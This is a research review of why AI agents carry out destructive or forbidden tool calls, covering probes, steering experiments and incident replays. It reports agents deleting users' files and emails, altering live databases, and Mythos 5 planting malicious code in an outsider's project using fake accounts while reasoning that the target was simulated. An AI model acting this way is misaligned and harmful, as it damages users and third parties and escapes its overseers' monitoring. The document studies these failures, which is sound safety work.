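The investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on a Mac when Sol ran rm -rf, a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. The command is so well known that Sol almost certainly represented its general effect. The mistake could lie in the path that followed the command, for example if Sol was in the wrong folder or wrote the path incorrectly. eWeek's account doesn't include the path or the request. Shumer had removed the technical barrier by switching on full-access mode. That isn't the same as agreeing to the deletion, but an agent that treats whatever isn't forbidden as allowed might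 not distinguish the two.

OpenAI had worked on part of the problem. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes training against overwriting users' changes, but that covers only one way to lose data.

An agent can also lose track of a limit it was given. Li and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which an agent deleted hundreds of emails in bulk. Software had compressed the long conversation to make room, and the compressed version left out the safety instructions. The agent no longer had those instructions to read, though it may have understood both the command and the mailbox.

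Unlike incident reports, experiments can vary one factor while holding the others fixed. In a test reported in OpenAI's Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as contributing harmful code to their software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

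The difference could come from how Astra interpreted its permissions, but not from misunderstanding the tools or the simulated targets, which were the same in both versions. An attack during a hacking exercise is very different from an accidental deletion, but the finding agrees with OpenAI's explanation of Sol and with the errors that Anthropic found in its own command classifier, most of which also concerned authorization. A similar experiment would be easy to run on the virtual machines by replaying the session from the moment Sol failed to find the names, once with the original request and once with "touch nothing else" added.

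## Reading risk from a model's hidden states

An agent that deletes the wrong files may have lacked information about the danger, or it may have had the information and deleted them anyway. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. For open models, researchers can look for this information by training a probe on the hidden states just before a tool call. Such probes pick up something related to risk, but their training labels make it hard to tell whether they detect an action's consequences or just the kind of tool involved.

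### Sorting calls into three tiers

Tatsat and Shater took recorded agent runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset and cut each one off just before a step, so that the text didn't include the next call. They fed this text to two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and recorded hidden states from six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma. Sparse autoencoders converted the hidden states into features, and the features from all the layers went into one long list, z. From 1,000 of these features, the probe estimates how likely the next call is to be low, medium or high risk:

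p(tier k) = exp(w_k · z + b_k) / Σ exp(w_j · z + b_j)

Each tier has its own weights w and constant b, and the sum runs over all three tiers. The probe's answer is the tier with the highest probability. On held-out data it was right for 90.3% of calls with GPT-OSS and 88.5% with Gemma:

| True tier | GPT-OSS: rated low | Medium | High | Gemma: rated low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
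| Low | 818 | 40 | 18 | 807 | 35 | 28 |
| Medium | 16 | 24 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| High | 17 | 3 | 49 | 21 | 7 | 61 |

Most of the calls are low-risk, so a probe that always predicted "low" would score 88.8% and 86.7%. The real probes beat those scores by less than two percentage points.

Accuracy is a poor measure, though, because it gives little weight to the rare tiers. The GPT-OSS probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, while always answering "low" would catch none. Macro-F1 shows this difference better because it averages the F1 scores of the three tiers equally. Always answering "low" scores 0.31 with either model. Tatsat and Shater's main results give 0.64 for the GPT-OSS probe and 0.62 for the Gemma probe, but their confusion matrices work out to 0.70 and 0.67, which agrees with their appendix. Probes on plain hidden states did better, with macro-F1 of 0.80 and 0.86 and accuracies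 of 94.0% and 96.3%.

The probes were much less successful on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where Tatsat and Shater applied them without retraining. They agreed with the expected tier for 46.6% of calls with GPT-OSS and 43.7% with Gemma, compared with 52.2% and 52.9% for probes on plain hidden states. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, since Tatsat and Shater had to use rules of thumb to assign the new tools to their three tiers.

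### Consequences or tool types?

The original labels also come from the keyword heuristic described earlier, which put 920 tools in the low tier, 27 in the medium tier and 21 in the high tier. The high tier includes deleteaccount and sendemail, but also getusertoken and python_exec. Because the labels are assigned by tool, a python_exec call that prints the date gets the same label as one that wipes a disk. A probe could therefore score perfectly by identifying the next tool, without any information about what the call will do.

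Tatsat and Shater suggest that their probe picks up cues about consequences, because its strongest features concern passwords, accounts and logins rather than tool names alone. But several of the high-risk tools handle passwords and accounts, so a probe that recognised the type of tool would probably rely on the same features. One of the top features for GPT-OSS is labelled "coordinates, measurements, data", which has no obvious connection to risk.

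A model's hidden states can be used to predict which tool it will call next. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states from two or three example requests for each tool, then matched each new request to the tool with the closest average. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state switched the model's call from one tool to the other in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. However, a separate sentence encoder that saw only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did. A risk probe might therefore depend on little more than the subject of the request.

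Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools to separate the request from the model's choice, since the new order sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. When it did, their readout for Gemma 3 4B matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B, the readout matched each answer 76 times, so it didn't follow the model's choice.

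### What a control task can rule out

A probe may also memorize which label goes with which tool. The randomized-label check described earlier comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which studied probes for parts of speech. The control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

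A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the hidden states, because it could learn almost any labelling of the words.

The equivalent for tool calls is to give each tool a random tier. If a probe learned the random tiers as easily as the real ones, it would probably be memorizing tools. If it learned the real tiers much more easily, that would show that tools in the same tier have something in common, but this could still be their type. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that random labels create an unnatural task, on which the best strategy is to memorize known words and guess the most common label for new ones. *Understanding AI from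 the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats control tasks as a standard baseline.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its probes could succeed just by detecting where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state came from, so the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The equivalent for tool calls would be to shuffle the labels among calls to the same tool. With keyword labels, every call to a tool has the same label, so shuffling would change nothing and couldn't show whether a probe detects anything about a call beyond the tool it uses.

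### The examples determine what the probe learns

A probe learns whatever best separates its groups of training examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) demonstrates this with office tasks, some with planted text meant to make Qwen2.5-7B call a harmful tool. When the text was present, the model made the harmful call in 141 cases and did not in 99. Another 40 cases contained no planted text.

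Sinha measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to separate the 141 harmful cases from all the others scored 1.0 at distinguishing cases with planted text from clean ones, even when the model had resisted the attack. Among the cases with planted text, it scored only 0.67 at predicting which ones would end in a harmful call. Training a probe on just those cases raised this to 0.85. The hidden states had contained the information, but the first probe had learned from its original training examples to detect the attack instead of the model's response to it. A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt also scored about 0.85, so this score was possible without access to the model's internals.

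Tatsat and Shater's risk probe may have a similar problem. In one share-trading episode from the Berkeley leaderboard, it rated all five steps high-risk, including two that only looked up an order or an account. Its ratings may have reflected the trading session as a whole rather than each call. Financial vocabulary alone doesn't explain the high ratings, because the probe rated 15 of 16 steps low-risk in a run about company accounts and share listings.

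### Tool need, tool errors and required capabilities

Some related probes have labels with a firmer basis. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal that it needs a tool. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a tool as necessary if the model failed. Across six models, their probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC was still at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, so differences between easy and hard tasks don't fully explain the result.

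Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, set a stricter standard, counting a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts. The need for a tool was fairly easy to read from the hidden states for arithmetic, where hard problems usually look hard, and less easy for factual questions. Both studies based their labels on what happened when the model tried the task. The equivalent for reversibility would be to try undoing the action and check the result, as Waghmare and Sufi did with files and databases.

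Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect incorrect calls, such as ones with a missing or wrong argument. They used the hidden state at the end of the written call, which is later than in the other studies but still early enough to stop the call from running. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.80 for most of the models analysed. Many also scored above 0.75 on types of error missing from their training data, which suggests they had learned something general about incorrect calls. However, the probes detect errors, which may be harmless, and could miss a correct call that deletes the only copy of a database.

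The probe closest to reversibility is one of three in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of what users' requests require. It predicts whether fulfilling a request would change anything outside the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 99.2% of the time. On 73 requests with misleading wording, it was right 97.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% for a classifier based on word counts, so the probe doesn't depend only on familiar words.

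Choo and colleagues emphasise that probes can read much more from a model's hidden states than the model expresses. When asked to state all three properties of a request, Llama got them all right 68.0% of the time, against 94.0% for the probes. But for changes to the outside world, Llama's own answers were nearly as accurate as the probe, at 98.0% against 99.2%. The labels also follow the verbs in the request, so setting an alarm, booking a flight and deleting a database all count as changes, whether or not anyone can undo them.

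### Information that the model may not use

These accuracies don't show that the model uses the information when it acts. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) notes the same limit for probes on full hidden states. Tatsat and Shater tested which features mattered to their probe. When they set ten features to zero, their GPT-OSS probe for tool need changed its answer in four of ten cases. They didn't rerun the model, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have chosen differently.

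Cheng and colleagues compared their probes' outputs with the models' actions. On held-out arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called a calculator it didn't need, or failed to call one it did need, 41.6% of the time. In most of the mismatches they traced, the probe had correctly identified whether the calculator was needed. When they used the probe's output to force or block the call, the mismatch rate fell to 9.4%. The hidden states evidently contained useful information that the model didn't act on.

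### A clean test of reversibility

Researchers do not appear to have published a probe trained directly on reversibility. The backup test suggested earlier would be a good start, but the details matter, because a probe could succeed just by detecting the words "no backup". One solution is to mention two databases in every prompt and say that last night's backup includes one but not the other:

| The backup includes | The call deletes | Can the assistant restore it? |
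|---|---|---|
| clients_2019 | clients_2019 | Yes |
| invoices_2019 | clients_2019 | No |
| invoices_2019 | invoices_2019 | Yes |
| clients_2019 | invoices_2019 | No |

The top two prompts contain the same command and the same words in a different order. Across all four prompts, neither which database is backed up nor which one the command deletes predicts the answer by itself. A linear probe can't succeed by using these two facts separately, so success would suggest that the model had already combined them.

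Every prompt should also state that the assistant is allowed to restore the backup and that no outsider has used the data. The prompts should end with the deletion call already written, as in the study by Yeats and colleagues. Otherwise the model might plan to delete when there is a backup and to ask when there isn't, and the probe could detect the planned call rather than reversibility.

The probe might still respond to any match between the two names. One could check this by replacing the backup with an audit of only one of the two databases, since an audit doesn't help to restore anything. If the probe responded to the audit as it did to the backup, it would not be detecting reversibility. The test cases should also include tools and safeguards missing from the training data, such as files with a version history. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gives actions new random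 names in each group of cases, which would stop a probe from relying on a word like "delete".

Some cases should involve a backup that someone has since removed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found evidence that models mark a removed object as gone everywhere, even if it was removed from only one place. If the assistant's model does this, deleting one of two backups might make the database look unrecoverable.

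*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) illustrates how easily such experiments go wrong. A model chose a path through a small network described in text, and Sion looked in its hidden states for information about the path it didn't choose. In the original design, the answer was always the endpoint with the lowest reward, which anyone could read from the prompt. After Sion changed the target, the probe got both versions of a scenario right in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a classifier using a few features of the text and the model's choice. A later design kept the model's choice fixed and changed which unchosen path continued, along with some other rules in the prompt. Accuracy was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

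Sion doesn't conclude from this that the model lacked the information, since another probe might have found it. A failure in the backup experiment would be informative only if the same probe could detect something simpler, such as which database the call names, and the model could correctly say, when asked, whether the deletion can be undone.

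## Why a correct judgment may not stop the action

An agent that calls a deletion dangerous when asked, but then carries it out, may be failing in one of three ways. The information behind its judgment may be missing when it chooses a tool. The information may be present but have little influence on the choice. Or it may have its normal influence but be outweighed by the agent's tendency to finish the task. Teaching the agent to recognise risks better should help in the first case but may do little in the other two.

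### One scenario, two prompts

Chen and colleagues gave a model each scenario with two different prompts. Each scenario has a user's task, some facts, a policy and several tools. The judgment prompt proposes a tool call and asks for one word, ALLOW or BLOCK. The action prompt asks what to do next. The 240 scenarios involve code repositories, data and access rights. The problem might be, for example, that a recipient has no authority to see the data or that nobody has approved a change. The main experiments use versions in which the call would run but the policy forbids it.

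Each prompt has its own margin:

m_J = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

m_A = ℓ(target call) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative call)

The judgment margin, m_J, is negative when the model favours BLOCK. The action margin, m_A, is the margin from the office example. On a forbidden call, both should be negative. But a model can correctly judge that a call should be blocked and still prefer to make it. This happened in 16 of 60 test scenarios with Qwen3-32B, 35 of 60 with Mistral Small 3.2 and all 60 with Gemma 3 27B.

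To check whether the information was missing, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on hidden states from the judgment prompts and applied it, without retraining, to hidden states from the action prompts. They removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK, worded the two prompts differently, and tested the probe on types of rule absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral (chance is 0.5). These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer scored highest.

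Scoring only a probe's yes-or-no answers could have wrongly suggested that the information was gone. In a separate and easier comparison, a probe on one of Qwen's layers ranked the cases perfectly, but its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. The scores had all shifted between the two kinds of prompt, so the old cut-off put every case on the same side. Moving the cut-off raised the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on permitted and forbidden cases) from 50% to 97%.

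So the information about the policy is still present, in a fairly simple form, when these models are about to act. The probe doesn't show whether they use it.

### Pushing the judgment towards "block"

Chen and colleagues tested this by steering the model. For each training scenario, they computed the gradient of m_J, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise that margin fastest. They averaged these gradients over scenarios with the same target tool and reversed the result to get a push towards BLOCK. They used m_A in the same way to get a push away from the forbidden call. Then they added each push, at matched size, to the hidden state at the end of the prompt in the 60 test scenarios.

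The judgment push worked well on judgments. It lowered m_J by 0.88 for Qwen, 6.5 for Mistral and 42.7 for Gemma. It did almost nothing to the choice of action:

| Model | Fall in m_A from the judgment push | Fall in m_A from the action push | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00199 | 0.09507 | 2.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.00165 | 0.04567 | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.00066 | 0.06405 | 1.0% |

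The last column shows the size of each effect but not its direction. For Gemma, which has the highest percentage, pushing the judgment towards BLOCK made the forbidden call very slightly more likely. With both stronger and weaker pushes, pushing the judgment always had less than 11% of the effect of pushing the action.

The low percentages are less striking than they look because the action push comes from the gradient of m_A, so it should be close to the most effective small change to that margin. Nearly any other direction would have a small effect by comparison.

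A random push of the same size is a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues ran this test in a single transcript, in which the words "Safety judgment: BLOCK" come before the question about the final action. They pushed the hidden state just before the word BLOCK and kept that word fixed. The judgment margin moved by 4.2 to 18.7, depending on the model. The later action margin fell by at most 0.0013, which was statistically indistinguishable from the effect of a random push. A push on the action itself, later in the same transcript, lowered the action margin by 0.044 to 0.212.

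An average direction might miss other routes from judgment to action, so Chen and colleagues also compared whole sets of directions. They took the 16 main directions that influence judgments, U_J, and the 16 that influence actions, U_A, and measured their overlap as

S = (1/16) ‖U_Jᵀ U_A‖²

S measures how much the two sets of directions overlap, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they span the same space. At the main layers, S was 2.5% for Qwen, 3.3% for Gemma and 0.9% for Mistral, compared with about 0.3% for random directions. Noise in the estimates alone doesn't explain the low overlap, because two sets of judgment directions from separate halves of the data overlapped by about half.

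The judgment directions still have some effect on actions. When Chen and colleagues kept only the part of Mistral's action push that lies within these directions and scaled it up to the push's full size, that part had almost half the effect of the whole push. For Qwen, the part within the judgment directions had about 9% of the effect of the part outside them. Pushing on the action can also change the judgment, sometimes in the wrong direction. Pushing Gemma away from the forbidden call moved its judgment towards ALLOW in all 60 scenarios.

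Pushing the model's internal state at one position doesn't change the prompt, so the model can still read the policy directly when it chooses an action. The experiments therefore show that little of any effect the policy has on the choice passes through the internal state that most strongly controls the verdict. They don't rule out an effect by other routes.

### The written verdict has more influence

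The strongest evidence against a complete separation comes from a different intervention. Each forbidden scenario has a twin that differs only in that the policy allows the call. Chen and colleagues copied the hidden state just before the verdict from one twin into the other, in both directions, for 120 swaps per model. As long as the written verdict stayed the same, the later action preference hardly changed.

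In Mistral, though, ten of the swaps changed the verdict from BLOCK to ALLOW or the reverse. When the new verdict went into the transcript, the action margin moved by 0.135 in the matching direction, compared with roughly zero for the other 110 swaps. This is limited evidence, since it rests on ten cases in one model. The verdict changed only once in Qwen and never in Gemma.

A simpler test supports the same conclusion in all three models. Chen and colleagues wrote either "Safety judgment: ALLOW" or "Safety judgment: BLOCK" just above the question about the next action. The BLOCK version lowered the action margin by 0.152 for Mistral, 0.132 for Qwen and 0.099 for Gemma. These drops were larger than those from the action push in the table.

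The written verdict therefore has a substantial effect on the action, but the model state that produces it has little. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treats a written verdict as new input, like any other text in the prompt. If that is right, an agent that writes down its judgment before choosing a tool should be more cautious than one that could state the same judgment but doesn't. However, the researchers supplied the verdicts in this test, so it doesn't show that a model's own verdicts would work as well.

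### What a scored preference leaves out

None of these models carried out a task. The researchers scored a fixed list of possible calls and reported how far the scores moved. A fall of 0.095 in Qwen's margin changes the preferred option only if the margin started between 0 and 0.095, so even the action push may have left many preferences unchanged. A real agent could also do something that isn't on the list, such as ask the user.

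The setting is artificial in other ways. The scenarios directly test only authorization, not harm or reversibility. The three models are much weaker than the best current agents. They also had no chance to reason, because the researchers scored the calls immediately after the prompt. Reasoning matters a good deal in a larger model.

### Inside Claude Mythos Preview before a destructive act

Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview as it took destructive actions in coding sessions. These were irreversible or hard-to-reverse operations that the user hadn't properly authorized or had explicitly ruled out. In one type of case, a developer asked a diagnostic question and the model altered a live database. In others, it deleted files without being asked or overwrote a colleague's branch. The experiments used earlier versions of the model, which behaved this way more often than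 the released one.

When the model broke rules or crossed boundaries, sparse autoencoder features often indicated some awareness that the action was unsafe or not allowed. A second tool, which turns hidden states into short verbal descriptions, gave similar results. In one training episode, the model had to delete files as part of a change, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool. While it considered emptying the files instead, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, and the model went on to empty them.

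That example also shows how hard these features are to interpret. The task required removing the files, and Anthropic accepts that emptying them was a valid solution. The feature may have reflected an implied restriction, since the model had no tool for deleting files, or something broader, such as the general idea of doing what one shouldn't. We can't determine from its label whether the model represented emptying these files as harmful.

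Steering gave firmer evidence about causes. Anthropic cut off real sessions just before a destructive act and let the model continue, as in its resampling test, while adding directions to the hidden states. It tried a large set of candidates, and three groups had reliable effects:

| Direction added | Examples | Deliberation | Destructive acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
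| Negative emotion | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful character | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

An emotion vector is a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to an emotion concept. Its effect on behaviour doesn't imply that the model feels anything. "Deliberation" here means the model writes out its reasoning before its next call.

Steering toward calm made the agent more reckless, and steering toward frustration made it more careful, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Anthropic compares the result to people in a bad mood, who tend to ruminate and to feel less able to act. On this reading, the positive vectors push the model to act at once, while the negative ones make it stop and think, which brings up the risks. The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive act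 than in similar sessions where the model paused to think, and the negative and careful vectors were less active.

Anthropic generally found that deliberation made destructive acts less likely, apparently because it made the risks more salient. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' experiments with written verdicts, because in both cases the model can read the consideration in text before it acts. But the two studies don't show that the mechanism is the same, since deliberation might also help the model notice a risk that it hadn't represented at all.

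The features for wrongdoing had a less straightforward effect. In some settings, moderately strengthening such a feature made the unwanted action more likely, while strengthening it further made the model refuse. In another case, both weakening and strengthening the feature reduced the behaviour. The model never considered the risky method and worked by ordinary means when the feature was weakened, but flagged the task as unsafe and declined when it was strengthened. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature encodes both the idea of the act and its bad connotation, so a small increase suggests the act and a large one triggers a refusal. The detailed example didn't involve a deletion, so it is unclear how far this applies to destructive acts. Still, the results mean that an active "risk" feature isn't enough to predict restraint.

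Anthropic also tested whether training had caused the problem. It cut off transcripts before various kinds of misconduct, then had the finished model and the base model, which had learned only to predict text, continue them. Compared with the base model, the finished model took destructive actions modestly less often, and its largest increases were in overeagerness and cheating on tasks. Training seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to push tasks to completion and, judging by the vectors for careful character, its tendency to deliberate.

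Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, still sometimes acts destructively. It came out in June 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

### Refusing in words after making the call

Outside the laboratory, an agent's stated judgment and its actions often appear in the same conversation. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for conversations in which the two conflict. They gave six models simulated jobs in regulated fields such as medicine, finance and law, with tools that return confidential records. Most of the requests were improper, and many used known tricks for getting models to misbehave. A run counts towards the gap if two conditions hold:

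GAP = (the final message refuses and reveals no personal data) and (the model made a forbidden call)

The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, came in three versions. One was neutral, one told the model to check that each call was authorized, and one encouraged it to use its tools freely. Even with the instruction to check, models refused in their final message but had made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs with improper requests. With encouragement to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so in 7.2% of the runs where it refused.

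Cartagena and Teixeira propose a "dual pathway hypothesis" that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. Chen and colleagues' results would fit this hypothesis well, but the order of events allows a simpler explanation for many of the 219 runs. The refusal that counts is the final message, which the model writes after all its calls have finished. A model could request the records, realize they are confidential only after the call has returned them, and then decline to pass them on.

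Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility. They argue that the 167 runs with exactly one forbidden call are hard to attribute to exploration, because the model stopped after that call. But a model that looked first and then recognised the problem would also make one call and then refuse. The tools' descriptions stated that the data was sensitive, so the model could have recognised the problem earlier. Also, most of the forbidden calls only read data. Reading a confidential record can permanently breach someone's privacy, but the results don't show that models would delete a database as readily before objecting.

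Some runs contain reasoning from before the call, which is more informative. A keyword classifier flagged 222 of 254 unsafe runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as cases where the model acknowledged a risk and went ahead. The classifier is rough, and Cartagena and Teixeira call this analysis exploratory. In one run, the model identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four sets of live credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. Software blocked the requests in that run, but in other versions of the experiment nothing would have blocked them.

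This model had the information but acted anyway, reasoning that something else would catch a mistake. That was a bad reason, because nobody had told it that the controls would work. Still, the case suggests that a model can recognise a risk, take it into account, and act anyway.

### Asking about an attack while it is under way

The UK AI Security Institute compared judgment and action more closely by replaying a real incident. In July 2026, the institute was testing Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a person with no connection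 to the test, and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. In long sessions, the model's software periodically replaces the conversation with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to this summary, each suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

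After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared another harmful step in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in three of 25 runs, down from 25. Three is alarming after such a plain instruction, but the drop is the larger effect. Sixteen earlier clarifications about the facts had made no measurable difference.

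Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they classified the attack as harmful to real people. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, although its reasoning more often included the possibility that it was in an alignment test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear mismatch between answers and actions remained in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. For the others, part of the apparent mismatch may come from asking about harm, which invites a cautious answer.

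Asking the model a separate question also brings up a subject it may not have been considering. In runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems between 11% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. In many of the remaining runs, the model may have been able to make the right judgment but didn't make it. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning, but written reasoning may be incomplete, so the hidden states could still represent a risk it doesn't mention.

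When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often reasoned badly. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be a simulated character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

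The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", in which wanting a conclusion shapes the argument for it. They think the most likely motive is completing the task, but note that their evidence for this is indirect. They didn't have access to details of the model's training, and all the scenarios were hacking exercises, where it is often reasonable to suspect that a target is simulated.

### Missing information, weak influence or a stronger goal

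A simplified rule helps to compare the explanations. Suppose an agent takes a risky action whenever

g > c × r

where g is the pull of the task, r is how strongly the model represents the risk at that moment, and c is how much this representation counts in the choice. If information is missing, r is low. If judgment and action are only weakly coupled, c is low. If the goal outweighs a recognised risk, g is high. All three produce the same action, so the action alone can't tell them apart.

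Missing information is the weakest of the three as a general explanation. Chen and colleagues' probes found policy information just before the choice, Anthropic found features for wrongdoing during the acts, and in the replay, the summary Mythos 5 was working from contained the relevant facts. Information does go missing in some cases, as in the mass deletion of emails, where compression removed the safety instructions. More subtly, the original summary from the hacking incident used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and so presented the model's earlier mistake to it as established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words before running their tests.

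A narrower version of this explanation has more support. The model may work out that an action is risky only when something prompts it to, so r would be low during the task and high when someone asks. This would explain the protective effect of deliberation and the many attacks with no mention of harm. It doesn't explain the scenarios in Chen and colleagues' study, where the probe could detect the information without prompting.

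Weak coupling has the most direct experimental support, because Chen and colleagues changed the judgment and measured the effect on the action preference. It also explains why a written verdict has an effect when the state behind it has little. But the evidence comes from three mid-sized models that had no chance to reason, and nobody has published the same experiment on a frontier agent in the middle of a long task. The influence of the wrongdoing features in Mythos Preview also seems to change direction with their strength, which no single value of c would describe.

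The replay does not establish weak coupling, even though the attacks continued as r rose with each clarification. Mythos 5 attacked in every run to begin with, so g may have been far above c × r. In that case, a moderate rise in r would have made no visible difference even with a normal value of c. The effect of each clarification would be easier to measure in a scenario where the model attacks about half the time.

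Anthropic speculates that Mythos Preview persisted in one case, despite signs of awareness, because the goal outweighed the risk. In its assessment of other hacking incidents, Anthropic also describes "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The 100 simulated hacking exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran further support this explanation. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack on an outsider, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. Opus 5 stopped mostly because an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise.

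But the words "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 runs, so the goal can't have been overwhelming. As with the effect hints in CAREFUL-Bench and the confirmation policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, an instruction had more effect than a description. This may be because models learn in training to follow instructions closely and get less practice at inferring limits from likely harm. That would be a form of weak coupling, with a low c for consequences and a higher c for explicit rules. This explanation also fits OpenAI's view that Sol treated actions as permitted unless someone had clearly forbidden them.

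Motivated reasoning doesn't fit neatly under any of the three, because it makes r depend on g. The goal would lower the model's estimate of the risk rather than outweigh it. The replay provides some evidence for this. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and its answers shifted towards "simulated" as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. If we ask an agent only at the start of a task, we may therefore overestimate the risk it will represent by the time it acts.

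The distinction matters for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. An agent that recognises a risk and overrides it may leave a record of doing so, but if it has persuaded itself that there is no risk, the action looks harmless in its reasoning. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another incident for this reason.

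## Whether the judgment holds under misleading framing

Mythos 5's own reasoning led it to treat a real person as simulated, and other people's words can also mislead an agent. A developer can give a deletion tool a harmless name, a manager can say that someone has already approved the deletion, or a document can contain a planted instruction to go ahead, but the deletion has the same effect in each case.

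### Changing the words and keeping the effects

A framing test keeps an action and its effects fixed, changes the words around it, and counts how often the model's answer changes. The answer can be a stated judgment or a tool call. Suppose x and x′ are two wordings of the same scenario, and d is 1 if the model approves or makes the call and 0 if it doesn't. Over N scenarios,

flip rate = (1/N) Σ |d(x′) − d(x)|

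net shift = (1/N) Σ (d(x′) − d(x))

Suppose the office assistant faces 100 versions of the storage problem and deletes clients_2019 in 10 of them (these numbers are invented). When the manager adds that there is nothing to worry about, it deletes clients_2019 in 25. The net shift is 15 points, but the flip rate is 25%, because the assistant starts deleting in 20 versions and stops in five. Most studies report only the net shift, which hides changes that cancel out.

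Some changes to a scenario should change the answer:

| Change | Can the assistant restore the database? | Should its answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has the name tidy_storage instead of delete_database | No | No |
| The manager says the matter is urgent | No | No |
| The manager says there is a backup, but there isn't | No | Not before the assistant has checked |
| The assistant finds a tested backup that it is allowed to restore | Yes | Yes |

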